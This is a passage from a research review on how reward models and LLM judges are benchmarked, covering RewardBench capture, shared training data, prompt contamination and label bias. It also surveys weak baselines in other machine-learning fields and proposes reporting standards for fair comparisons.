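*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for 24 existing scalar reward models, none of them from Malik's team. Their scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.87, a rough figure for outside models. RewardBench scores are about equally spread out in the two groups (standard deviations of 4.8 for these 24 and 5.0 for Malik's 14), so a narrower range isn't distorting the comparison. For groups this small, 0.87 and 0.90 are practically the same, so these correlations are weak evidence of capture.

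A correlation would also not reveal any inflation that raised all the outside models' scores by a similar amount, so it is more informative to compare the scores themselves. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 73.1 on RewardBench 2 and 92.5 on RewardBench. One of Malik and colleagues' models, built on the same Llama model, scores almost the same on RewardBench 2 (72.6) but only 88.9 on RewardBench. More generally, if you fit a straight line to the team's 14 models to predict RewardBench scores from RewardBench 2 scores, all 24 outside models score above the line, by a median of about 5 points.

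Malik and colleagues tuned their models for other uses or trained them for exploration, so these models serve as a rough control group for those competing on RewardBench. The 5-point gap fits the idea of capture better than the correlations do. It could also mean that RewardBench 2 happens to suit models from the laboratory that built it, although the team says it didn't tune the benchmark to them.

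### Gains that reached few other tests

Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on seven newer benchmarks by their count, though their published scores cover six. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average score on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed flat. Splitting the 24 models at a RewardBench score of 90 makes the pattern clearer.

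| Benchmark | Mean of the 10 models below 90 | Mean of the 14 models above 90 | Difference | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 93.1 | +8.4 | |
| RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 71.7 | +15.8 | 0.87 |
| JudgeBench | 61.7 | 63.7 | +2.0 | 0.42 |
| RM-Bench | 68.4 | 70.4 | +2.0 | 0.39 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 59.3 | 61.1 | +1.8 | 0.49 |
| RMB (49 kinds of everyday task) | 65.2 | 65.8 | +0.6 | 0.05 |
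| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 61.1 | 60.9 | −0.1 | −0.03 |

The gains carried over to RewardBench 2, RewardBench's successor, but hardly to any other benchmark. RewardBench 2 exaggerates differences somewhat because it requires picking the best of four responses, but that can't explain a gap of 15.8 points when the gaps on other benchmarks are 2 points or less.

One model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, distorts the correlations. It scores 94.4 on RewardBench but only 52.3 on human votes, where random guessing would score 50. Either the model is very brittle or something went wrong when Liu and colleagues ran it. Without it, the correlations with human votes and RMB rise to 0.17 and 0.19, both still weak. The correlations with the other three tests outside the RewardBench family rise to between 0.48 and 0.66.

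About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are human-written and previously unreleased, so memorising old test items can't explain developers' gains there. They more likely improved at skills the two benchmarks share, such as refusing harmful requests and spotting fluent answers to a slightly different question. These improvements are real in that they appear on new items, but they don't amount to a better reward model in general.

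RewardBench can also understate progress. The Skywork team's new 8-billion-parameter model scores 96.4 on RewardBench, only 1.3 points above the best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. On the six newer tests, its lead is 13.8 points (84.0 compared with 70.2). The model uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss, but the team trained it on 26 million preference pairs filtered with help from human annotators and AI judges.

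It is unclear whether the newer tests will follow the same course as RewardBench. Liu and colleagues tracked their average score on several of them while experimenting with how to build the training data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a first hint. It tests whether reward models prefer the response that meets a particular user's stated needs. The new Skywork model averages 68.5% over the three topics, while InternLM2-7B-reward, from 2024, averages 70.9%, even though it trails the Skywork model by more than 22 points on the six newer tests above.

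I would be wrong to call that proof of overfitting, and so would anyone else, because the main results withhold the user's history.

The reward models had to infer what each user wanted. Human raters also rated the preferred responses somewhat more helpful in general, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4 for the rejected ones, so the test doesn't measure personal fit alone. Still, a 22-point lead on one group of tests disappeared on the next.

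### One dataset behind most of the leaders

Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Much of this overlap comes from two Skywork reward models from 2024 and the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train them. A proposed judge that beats ten leaderboard models may therefore have beaten only three or four independent ones. The 24 models used to compute the correlations above are also not all independent.

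Two of Malik and colleagues' training runs differ only in their preference data, so comparing them shows how this dataset affects a reward model. Both start from the same Tulu model and train for one epoch at the same learning rate.

| Test | Tulu data | Skywork data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 | +8.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.8 | +5.8 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 66.1 | −0.8 |
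| Preference Proxy Evaluations, checkable answers | 60.8 | 59.5 | −1.3 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 63.5 | 61.0 | −2.5 |
| Best-of-16, average over seven tasks | 53.6 | 49.2 | −4.4 |

The Skywork data raise the score on both versions of RewardBench and lower it on everything else. A second run with the Tulu data gave similar results except on checkable answers, where it scored 58.8, so the difference there may be noise. The best-of-16 result also favours the Tulu data, because a Tulu model wrote the candidate responses and the Tulu data include responses from that model. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a popular dataset could raise scores across a whole leaderboard without making its models better elsewhere.

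This can happen without bad faith. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed the dataset to be small and strong in areas such as mathematics and code, and the test they reported was RewardBench. They compared eight loss functions on that benchmark and found that the standard one scored highest, at 93.8, with four others within half a point. They also trained versions that reached 96.8 but did not release them, partly because they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better training signal.

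Later developers modified the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model and reported small gains. One of the modified models, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scores 95.0 on RewardBench, while the second version of the original scores 94.3. On the six newer tests, however, it averages 67.0, slightly below the original's 67.4. The Skywork team has an interest in this comparison because it made the original, and it warns that the result may not apply to other model families.

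### The overlapping prompts

While the Skywork team was writing its 2024 paper, the maintainers of RewardBench told the team that about 5,000 prompts in its training data might overlap with the benchmark. Nearly all came from Magpie Ultra, a part of the data in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the questions and the answers. In the Magpie method, a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and fills in a plausible question. A model can reproduce prompts from its training data this way, and the maintainers suspected that Llama had done so. Some RewardBench items derive from prompts in widely used training sets such as Alpaca.

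The maintainers supplied a script for finding shared sequences of 7 to 13 words. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and two other popular preference datasets.

| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, cleaned version | 445 | 460 |

The team removed the matching pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3, whereas both should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them. The cleaned data still matched 460 benchmark prompts, so the team also removed every matching pair, and the scores hardly changed.

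It's unclear whether cleaning improved the models. In Malik and colleagues' two pairs of runs with identical settings, RewardBench scores differed by 0.1 and 0.3 points. The gains of 0.6 and 0.5 points after cleaning are larger, but two pairs are a small sample, and the retraining also added a validation set to decide when to stop. On the six newer tests, the smaller model's average fell by 1.3 points after cleaning, and the larger model's rose by 0.8.

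The most likely reason the effect was small is that only the questions leaked. The training responses were new, and their preference labels came from an older reward model, so the data didn't contain the benchmark's answers. Familiar questions can still affect results, though. In the study by Singh and colleagues described earlier, 17 of 18 fine-tuned judges did worse on new questions.

Counts of matching prompts can also overstate the problem. When the same team prepared its much larger 2025 dataset, about 23% of the samples flagged in the first round were false alarms, such as common phrases. Matches are a reason to retrain on clean data and compare the scores, since the count itself doesn't measure how far a score is off.

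### Labels from GPT-4

A benchmark can favour some models even if none of its prompts leak. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer a fair test of the best reward models. GPT-4 decided which response was correct for some of its trick questions, so a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences would share the benchmark's mistakes and score higher for them. They also note that the correct solutions in the mathematics items put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading, so a model could learn to prefer the box without checking any mathematics.

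The argument is plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't measure the effect, and they were introducing a rival dataset labelled by people. Scores in the 2024 Skywork paper suggest that GPT-4's labels aren't enough on their own to produce a high score on the trick-question section. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, yet the two models trained on it score only 67.3 and 71.7 on that section. The two Skywork models score 87.3 and 91.4, though GPT-4 labelled only about a tenth of their data. That tenth pairs polished but wrong answers with better ones, much like the trick questions, so its content may have helped more than the source of its labels.

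RewardBench 2 may have a milder version of the problem. In its factuality section, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on which response was accurate, and GPT-4o also labelled the Tulu preference data. Malik and colleagues trained five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the Tulu data and, separately, on the Skywork data. All five scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality with the Tulu data. The shared labeller could explain part of this gap, but the Tulu dataset is also more than three times as large and covers different topics. Having people relabel the factuality items would separate these explanations.

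### Picking the best of several answers

A benchmark lead could still be useful if it predicted results in practice. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

This relationship is strong across the whole range of models but less reliable for choosing between two good ones. Among the 17 models with full published results, the correlation with best-of-16 results is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three deliberately bad models. For the same 14 models, the correlation is 0.43 for the original RewardBench, 0.81 for RM-Bench, and 0.85 and 0.88 for the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Because the models are few and related, the order of the top three correlations means little.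 It is still striking that the human votes, on which a high RewardBench score made no difference, track best-of-16 results most closely.

The team used a fairly weak model to write the 16 responses, because stronger models got so many right that the reward models had little to choose between. With a strong generator, a better reward model would probably bring a smaller gain.

Other ways of validating a judge can be more misleading. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. To see what this was worth, Landesberg calculated the share of the possible improvement that the judge captured:

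$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's picks} - \text{random picks}}{\text{perfect picks} - \text{random picks}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was only 21%, and the judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get bad ones, so a judge that detects this difference will correlate with the reference scores even if it can't pick the better response to a given prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of its comparisons were ties. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. Pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench only compare responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts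 can't inflate their results. The study takes its reference scores as given, so errors in them would lower the recovery figure.

### Training chatbots

Benchmark scores predict reinforcement learning results even less well. Malik and colleagues started with a chatbot that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks and trained versions of it with 17 reward models. Nine of the reward models matched the chatbot in base model and training prompts, and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The chatbots trained with these nine all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear relation to the reward models' scores. Only reward models with much lower scores gave noticeably worse results. One that scored 42.0 produced a chatbot that averaged 56.4, and one that scored 6.1 produced a chatbot that averaged 38.0.

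The plateau may be flatter than it would be in ordinary use because the result reported for each reward model is the best checkpoint over various training settings, which gives weaker reward models more chances to catch up. The mismatched reward models are a clearer warning that a reward model can be excellent for one purpose and nearly useless for another. The highest-scoring one, at 72.9, was built on a different Llama model. It was the best of the 17 at picking from 16 responses, but the chatbot trained with it averaged 54.5, almost no improvement on the starting point.

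Ma and colleagues report better results for their personalised benchmark, which they call a faithful predictor of later performance. Its scores have a rank correlation of 0.37 with the quality of trained chatbots and 0.26 for best-of-16, both higher than for the two older personalised tests they compared. But they used only six reward models, and a random ordering of six would reach at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. They also graded the chatbots on the same questions and user criteria as the benchmark, which favours it over the two older tests.

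In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest chatbot. They trained Llama 3.3 70B with each of three reward models and tested the resulting chatbots on three benchmarks graded by AI judges.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
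| Trained on English data | 79.9 | 73.7 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Trained on multilingual data | 82.4 | 69.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Older baseline | 70.7 | 66.9 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The older baseline trails the multilingual reward model by 11.7 points on RM-Bench, yet the chatbot trained with it does better on all three tests. Part of the reason may be that each chatbot was trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so one was trained on multilingual prompts and then tested largely in English. The multilingual reward model is also much less affected by answer length, which RM-Bench rewards but AI judges that favour long answers may not. A paper that proposed this model because of its RM-Bench score could have correctly reported a 2.5-point lead over the English reward model, but its chatbot scores 17 points lower than the English model's on Arena Hard.

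## Surveys of weak baselines in other areas of machine learning

Nobody has counted how often papers on judges and reward models use weak or copied baselines. Researchers in other areas of machine learning have made such counts, and some have re-run published methods against baselines they tuned themselves. Most of these audits appeared between 2019 and 2024 and cover methods that are now old. But the problem of weak baselines returned in 2025, when several groups announced surprising results from training language models to reason.

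### How often papers copy scores or use weak baselines

The largest survey covers machine translation. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, searched the main computational linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title. They kept the 769 that compared the translation quality of at least two systems. They noted whether each paper copied scores from earlier work and whether it tested any difference for statistical significance. If a paper didn't mention one of these practices, they assumed it hadn't done it.

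Copying scores was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 did it. Significance testing peaked at 65% of papers in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. The two trends are connected, because testing a difference requires the other system's translations, and someone who copies a score doesn't have them.

Copied scores also tended to come from systems that used different data. In 38.5% of the 2019 and 2020 papers, the compared systems had not used exactly the same training, validation and test data. Marie and colleagues checked this only for papers that copied scores, so nearly every paper that copied must have had the problem. They also measured how such differences can affect BLEU, a score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Lowering the maximum length of training sentences from 120 tokens to 60 reduced an English-German system's BLEU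 from 30.9 to 26.6. Preparing the text differently before scoring changed the BLEU of the same set of translations by up to 2.9 points.

Marie and colleagues didn't re-run the copied baselines, so none of this shows that those baselines were weak. They counted comparisons that couldn't support the conclusions drawn from them, and some of those conclusions may still have been right. They even remark that translation papers had moved to stronger baselines over the decade.

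McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted weak baselines directly. They reviewed neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow, which are supposed to be faster than standard numerical methods. In their definition, a fair comparison has to follow two rules:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
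2. Use an efficient numerical method as the baseline.

The first rule matters because a standard solver also runs faster when it is allowed to be less accurate, so comparing a rough network with a precise solver doesn't show that the network is the faster method. Singhi and colleagues found a similar mistake in comparisons between reward models and majority voting, which left out the compute the reward models used to write their checks.

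McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of every researcher they knew in the area, then everything that cited two key articles. Of the 358 candidate papers, 82 compared a network's speed with that of a standard method on a fluid problem. In 76 of these, the network was claimed to outperform the standard method, and 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule. Another 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim passed papers when they were unsure, but the verdicts still depend on two specialists' view of which numerical methods are efficient. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

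McGreivy and Hakim also looked at how often researchers leave out comparisons that their method loses. Physics-informed neural networks are known to be slower than standard solvers, so the review had excluded them. In a random sample of 60 papers that used these networks on fluid problems, only 7 reported their speed relative to a standard solver anywhere in the text, and 5 did so in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. Published comparisons will therefore show too many wins, even if every baseline in them is strong.

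### What was left after tuning the baselines

Somebody has to rerun the experiments to find out how many of the new methods would have lost to strong baselines, because a count of weak baselines doesn't show this.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) checked for weak baselines in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They found 18 full-length papers in four conference series from 2015 to 2018 that used deep learning to recommend a list of items. They could reproduce 7 of them with the original code and data. They then tuned several simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, trying 35 settings for each. For 6 of the 7 papers, the simple methods often beat the deep-learning method.

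In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, a larger study, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) covered six conference series and raised the number of search tries per baseline to 50. They found 26 papers and could reproduce 12. Simple methods outperformed 8 of the 12 new ones. After they added older linear models to the baselines, only one new method was still clearly ahead, and only on one dataset.

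Neural collaborative filtering, a method from 2017, illustrates how this happened. Its developers varied only one setting of their nearest-neighbour baseline, and their code used the test data to set the number of training epochs. The table shows how often the top five recommendations included the item a user had actually chosen, after Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues fixed both problems.

| Method | Pinterest | MovieLens |
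|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by item | 71.0% | 48.3% |
| Best simple graph-based method | 71.1% | 49.2% |
| SLIM, a linear model | Not reported | 55.9% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 70.2% | 54.9% |

On MovieLens, the neural method beats every simple baseline by more than 5 points and loses only to SLIM, the linear model. But later researchers used it as their state-of-the-art baseline, so its weak comparison in 2017 made it easier for their papers to show an improvement. Computing time doesn't explain why SLIM was left out, because SLIM trains on this dataset in 4 minutes and the neural method takes 4 hours.

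These re-tests are slightly biased towards the baselines. A new method had to beat several older ones, and the best of several is more likely to have scored well by chance. Some new methods also lost an advantage from test-set selection when Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues chose the number of epochs on validation data, so better baselines are not the only reason they fell behind. Nobody knows how the methods in the 14 papers that couldn't be reproduced would have done.

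The closest parallel to reward model research is probably metric learning, where much of the work consists of proposing new loss functions. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a user can search by example. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, describe three faults in this literature. Most papers had no validation set and reported the highest test score reached during training. Researchers tested their own loss function on a newer network than the one used for older loss functions. Many also kept copying very low scores for two classic loss functions from 2006, and some of those scores seem to come from a flawed implementation in a 2016 paper. Musgrave and colleagues don't say how many papers had each fault, and they don't describe a systematic sample.

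Their re-test, however, is one of the best examples of equal tuning. They gave 14 methods the same network and the same search:

1. They set aside half of the image classes for testing and divided the other half into four parts.
2. For each candidate setting, they trained on three parts and validated on the fourth, in all four combinations.
3. They tried 50 settings per method this way, using an optimiser that learns from earlier tries.
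4. They trained ten times with the best setting and averaged the test results.

The table shows the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class.

| Test images | Contrastive loss, 2006 | Triplet loss, 2006 | Best of 12 newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

Many papers had reported scores more than twice those of the contrastive loss. With equal tuning, the best newer method is about 5% better on cars, 4% better on products and slightly worse on birds. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as a fairly flat line. That is a little harsh, because leads of 3 to 4 points are much larger than the variation between their runs. But a different method wins on each dataset, so none of the newer ones is a clear replacement for the contrastive loss.

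Equal tuning also put one method, FastAP, at a disadvantage here. It did poorly with the batch size of 32 images that all methods shared, but performed about as well as the rest with batches of 256. Lin and colleagues' comparison of reward model objectives has the same limitation because it uses a single learning rate.

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten comparisons between neural networks and baselines for solving fluid equations, using a stronger baseline each time. The stronger baseline beat the neural network in seven. One claimed speed-up of about 1,000 times fell to 7 times, and another of 24 times became a tenfold slowdown. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole literature.

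Since then, some researchers in scientific machine learning have tried to change how the field runs comparisons. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues offer shared datasets and metrics with a hidden test set, which makes test-set selection much harder. The framework could also help with tuning if each method's supporters enter it themselves, since they have an incentive to tune it well.

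### Reinforcement learning for language models

In 2025, a series of papers reported that language models became much better at mathematics after reinforcement learning with very little guidance, such as a single training problem or even random rewards. The natural baseline is the model before training, so researchers could not have chosen the wrong one, but the baseline scores were still too low.

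Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven of these papers, chosen for their popularity on the social network X, where they had from 50,000 to 500,000 or more views. They counted a baseline as too low if the paper's score for the untrained model was below the one in the developer's official release or in a standardised evaluation. The standardised scores came from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025), which had tested how well published reasoning results hold up under a common setup. Most of the seven papers had baselines that were much too low. In several, the model scored worse after training than the untrained model did in the official or standardised evaluation.

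The first of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on 500 competition problems. It reported a score of 49% for the untrained model, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. Two other papers on reinforcement learning report 63.6% and 64.8%, so the lower figure looks wrong. The table shows how the reported gains change with the higher baseline.

| Reward used in training | Reported gain, in points | Gain over a baseline of 64.3% |
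|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | About 13 |
| The model's own majority vote | 26.5 | About 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | About 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | About 6 |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 | About 1 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because it compares a trained model under one evaluation with an untrained model under another. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores by 15 points, in which case the gains would remain. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-evaluating all the models would be better, but said the papers had not released their trained models, as far as they knew. Their essay therefore shows that the evidence for the gains was poor, but not how large the gains were. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) calls the essay an attempt to replicate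 the seven papers, which overstates it, since the essay only compares published numbers.

Some of the official scores also came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training. This is reasonable if the claim is that training taught the model to reason.

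Other explanations for the gains soon followed. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points to unequal budgets for testing the trained and untrained models, trained models' tendency to answer where they used to abstain, and contamination. *Unreliable Results of Reinforcement Learning Due to Data Contamination* (2025) notes that most of the surprising results come from Qwen2.5 models and argues that contaminated benchmarks make these results unreliable.

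### How much of a gain is only answer format

In *Same Answer, New Box* (October 2026), Lyu avoided the problem of mixed evaluations by scoring the same stored outputs twice. Most benchmarks use a small program, called an extractor, to find the final answer in a model's text. Many extractors look first for an answer inside a LaTeX box, the format that models trained on mathematics learn to use. If a model without that training writes "The correct answer is B" without a box, such an extractor may mark a correct answer wrong.

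Lyu compared extractors copied from public code with a single one that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. If $g_{\text{public}}$ is the gain from training according to a public extractor and $g_{\text{fixed}}$ is the gain according to Lyu's, the share that comes only from format is

$$\frac{g_{\text{public}} - g_{\text{fixed}}}{g_{\text{public}}}$$

On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain was 30.6 points with two public extractors and 9.8 with Lyu's, so format accounts for 68% of the apparent gain.

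Lyu looked for released pairs of models that differed only in reinforcement learning, and tested seven in the main study. Four pairs, all with 7-billion-parameter models, showed a clear gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Across these four, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the gain. When other language models read a sample of the responses in place of the extractor, the estimate was 77%.

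The result depends heavily on the pair and the extractor. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, the format share was only 2%, because the untrained model already used the box when the prompt asked for it. On the science questions, a third public extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, measured a gain of 1 point, compared with 30.6 for the first two. Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, so the 82% isn't an estimate of how much any published gain would shrink.

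Comparisons between fine-tuned judges and their base models are prone to the same error. Training teaches the judges to end with the exact label the scoring program checks for, while the base model may give the right verdict in a form the program doesn't detect. If someone kept both models' responses, Lyu's method could show how much of CompassJudger-2's gain over its base model on JudgeBench comes from this difference in format, without any new training.

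### How far this applies to judges

The practices behind these results also appear in judge papers. J1's developers selected their model on RewardBench, much as recommender researchers chose epochs on the test data. Papers copy scores for PandaLM and JudgeLM from earlier papers, as they did for the contrastive loss. Judge research probably has weak baselines too, since they turned up in translation, recommendation, image search, fluid dynamics and mathematical reasoning.

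Applying the rates from these audits, such as the 79% for fluid equations, to judge papers would be a mistake, because people tend to audit a field after noticing something wrong with it. The audits also count different problems. Copied scores, slow numerical methods and unreadable answers can all make a baseline look worse than it is, but a field can have many of one and few of another. Most judge papers at least test several systems on a common benchmark, and some of their reported leads have held up in matched re-tests.

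Closed models make a full audit harder. Musgrave and colleagues could train a newer network with a loss function from 2006, but nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild GPT-4o with a different training method or check whether its training data included the test items. If the company withdraws a model, only the old score remains. Stoltz and colleagues recommend starting with small, open models largely because others can replicate the results. Closed models are easy to run while they are available, though, whereas more than half of the recommender papers could not be rerun because code or data was missing or broken. Closed baselines therefore mostly hinder claims about methods, and hinder product comparisons much less.

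Prompts are harder to search than the settings in these older studies. A loss function has a few numerical settings with sensible ranges, which 50 tries cover fairly well. Prompts have no such ranges, so a baseline may still lose after a long search because nobody thought of the wording that suits it, as may have happened in LitBench. But trying a prompt requires no training. The larger recommender study fitted 41,000 models, which took 253 days of computing time, while a full search for one open judge would cost about $300 at Salinas and colleagues' prices.

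The labels also differ, because a fluid solver's error can be calculated, while many judge benchmarks measure agreement with people who don't fully agree with each other. A proposed judge trained on the same raters' preferences can learn their particular tastes, and its lead over a prompted baseline may come from that. Tuning the baseline's temperature or output format won't reveal this, but adding a few examples of the raters' choices to its prompt might. Translation and recommendation have a milder version of this problem, since one reference translation or one user's clicks are only a sample of what people would accept.

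Finally, judge papers usually claim much smaller improvements, such as a lead of two points, which a stronger baseline could more easily erase. By contrast, one of the neural networks for fluid equations was still 7 times faster than its baseline after that baseline had become more than 100 times faster.

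## Standards for a fair comparison

Most of the rules needed for a fair comparison of judges already exist somewhere in machine learning. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item reporting checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. It is intended for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Its scope excludes papers on machine learning methods, which include most judge papers, though Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues say parts of the checklist could still be useful for them. The items most relevant to judges cover how researchers selected and tuned their model, why their baselines are appropriate, whether test data leaked into training, and how uncertain the results are.

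There is some evidence that checklists change what authors disclose. About half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year, and the figure rose above 75%, although sharing stayed optional. Other changes between the two years may have contributed to the rise. A checklist might also have less effect on baselines, because running a stronger baseline is much more work than attaching code.

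### A stated tuning budget for every row

Dodge and colleagues asked authors to report how much search went into a result, and Kapoor and colleagues also ask how they optimised their baselines. Although no published standard combines these requests, together they suggest that every row of a results table should report the number of configurations tried, the data used to choose among them and the compute used in the search.

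For judge P, the invented example from the first section, the notes could read as follows:

- P: twelve prompts and eight checkpoints, chosen on 500 validation pairs.
- X, P's base model: the same twelve prompts on the same 500 pairs, no training.
- R, a released reward model: its developers' checkpoint and template, no search.
- Q, an older judge: score copied from its paper, search unknown.

Reporting how much each judge was tuned takes almost no effort if the developers keep a log from the start, but the record is nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. With that report, readers can see that the baseline, R, had no search and discount the proposed judge P's lead accordingly, though the comparison is still not a fair one.

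Giving both sides the same number of tuning tries can still favour one of them. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) show this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* using a single training algorithm, AdamW. They defined a narrow range of settings for it and a wide range that contained the narrow one. They ran 100 settings from each range on eight tasks, then simulated a developer limited to 20 tries. The narrow range gave better results on every task, though sometimes by very little. On one image classification task, the error rate was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the wide one, because 20 tries were too few to find the good settings in the wide range.

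Dahl and colleagues conclude that the tuning procedure is part of the method. On that view, a paper can claim that a proposed judge P, tuned over twelve prompts, beats a baseline X tuned over the same twelve. This claim is narrower than "P beats X", but it is what the experiment tested. A method that needs little tuning deserves credit for it, and the fairest way to give that credit is to report each method's expected best score after, for example, 1, 5 and 20 tuning tries.

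The proposed judge and the baseline also need to be tuned for the same goal. Salinas and colleagues chose their judges for low cost as well as agreement with voters, so comparing them on agreement alone with a judge tuned only for agreement would understate their merits.

No log can record all the tuning a method has received. If researchers try 1,000 ideas and publish the one that worked, they have tuned it implicitly, and Dahl and colleagues consider that effort nearly impossible to quantify.

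### Validation data and thresholds

Choosing configurations on validation data only is standard advice, and Kapoor and colleagues include it in their checklist. Choosing them on the test set probably does little harm when that set is large, but on one as small as JudgeBench it can inflate a score by about two points through chance.

Setting aside a validation set leaves less labelled data for testing. If a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs and holds out 300 for validation, the standard error of the test score grows by about 20%. Developers can avoid splitting their data by declaring one public benchmark the validation set and leaving it out of the results. J1, which used RewardBench for selection, would only have had to drop the RewardBench row or label it as validation.

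A sensible rule for thresholds is to choose them the same way for every system and fix their values on held-out data. This rule is again a synthesis, although *MiniCheck* follows it in both of its sets of results. A paper can use the midpoint for every system or the best value on validation data for every system, but it shouldn't use one for its own judge and the other for the baselines.

A few hundred labelled examples are enough to tune a threshold without retraining the model. If a baseline gives only a written answer, with no score, the researcher can use the same examples to choose its prompt. The cut-off for declaring a tie in a pairwise test also needs tuning.

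### The untrained base model and a current strong one

A paper about a fine-tuned judge should include the judge's own base model as a baseline, with the same prompt, output format and number of samples. Many papers already include the base model somewhere. The requirement to match everything else comes from combining the earlier findings on prompts and output formats. The developers already have the base model's weights, so they only need to run it.

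Using the same prompt for both models can still favour the trained judge, which has seen that wording thousands of times. A second row reporting the base model's score with its own best prompt would show how large this advantage is. The program that extracts the verdicts should also accept a clearly stated answer in any form, as Lyu's extractor does, because otherwise the paper may be measuring how well the models follow a template.

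Papers also often lack a strong recent baseline, which may come from a neighbouring field. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics for translations and summaries. Both give a text a score that should match human judgement. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations in either field go to the other, so each field repeats mistakes that the other has already studied.

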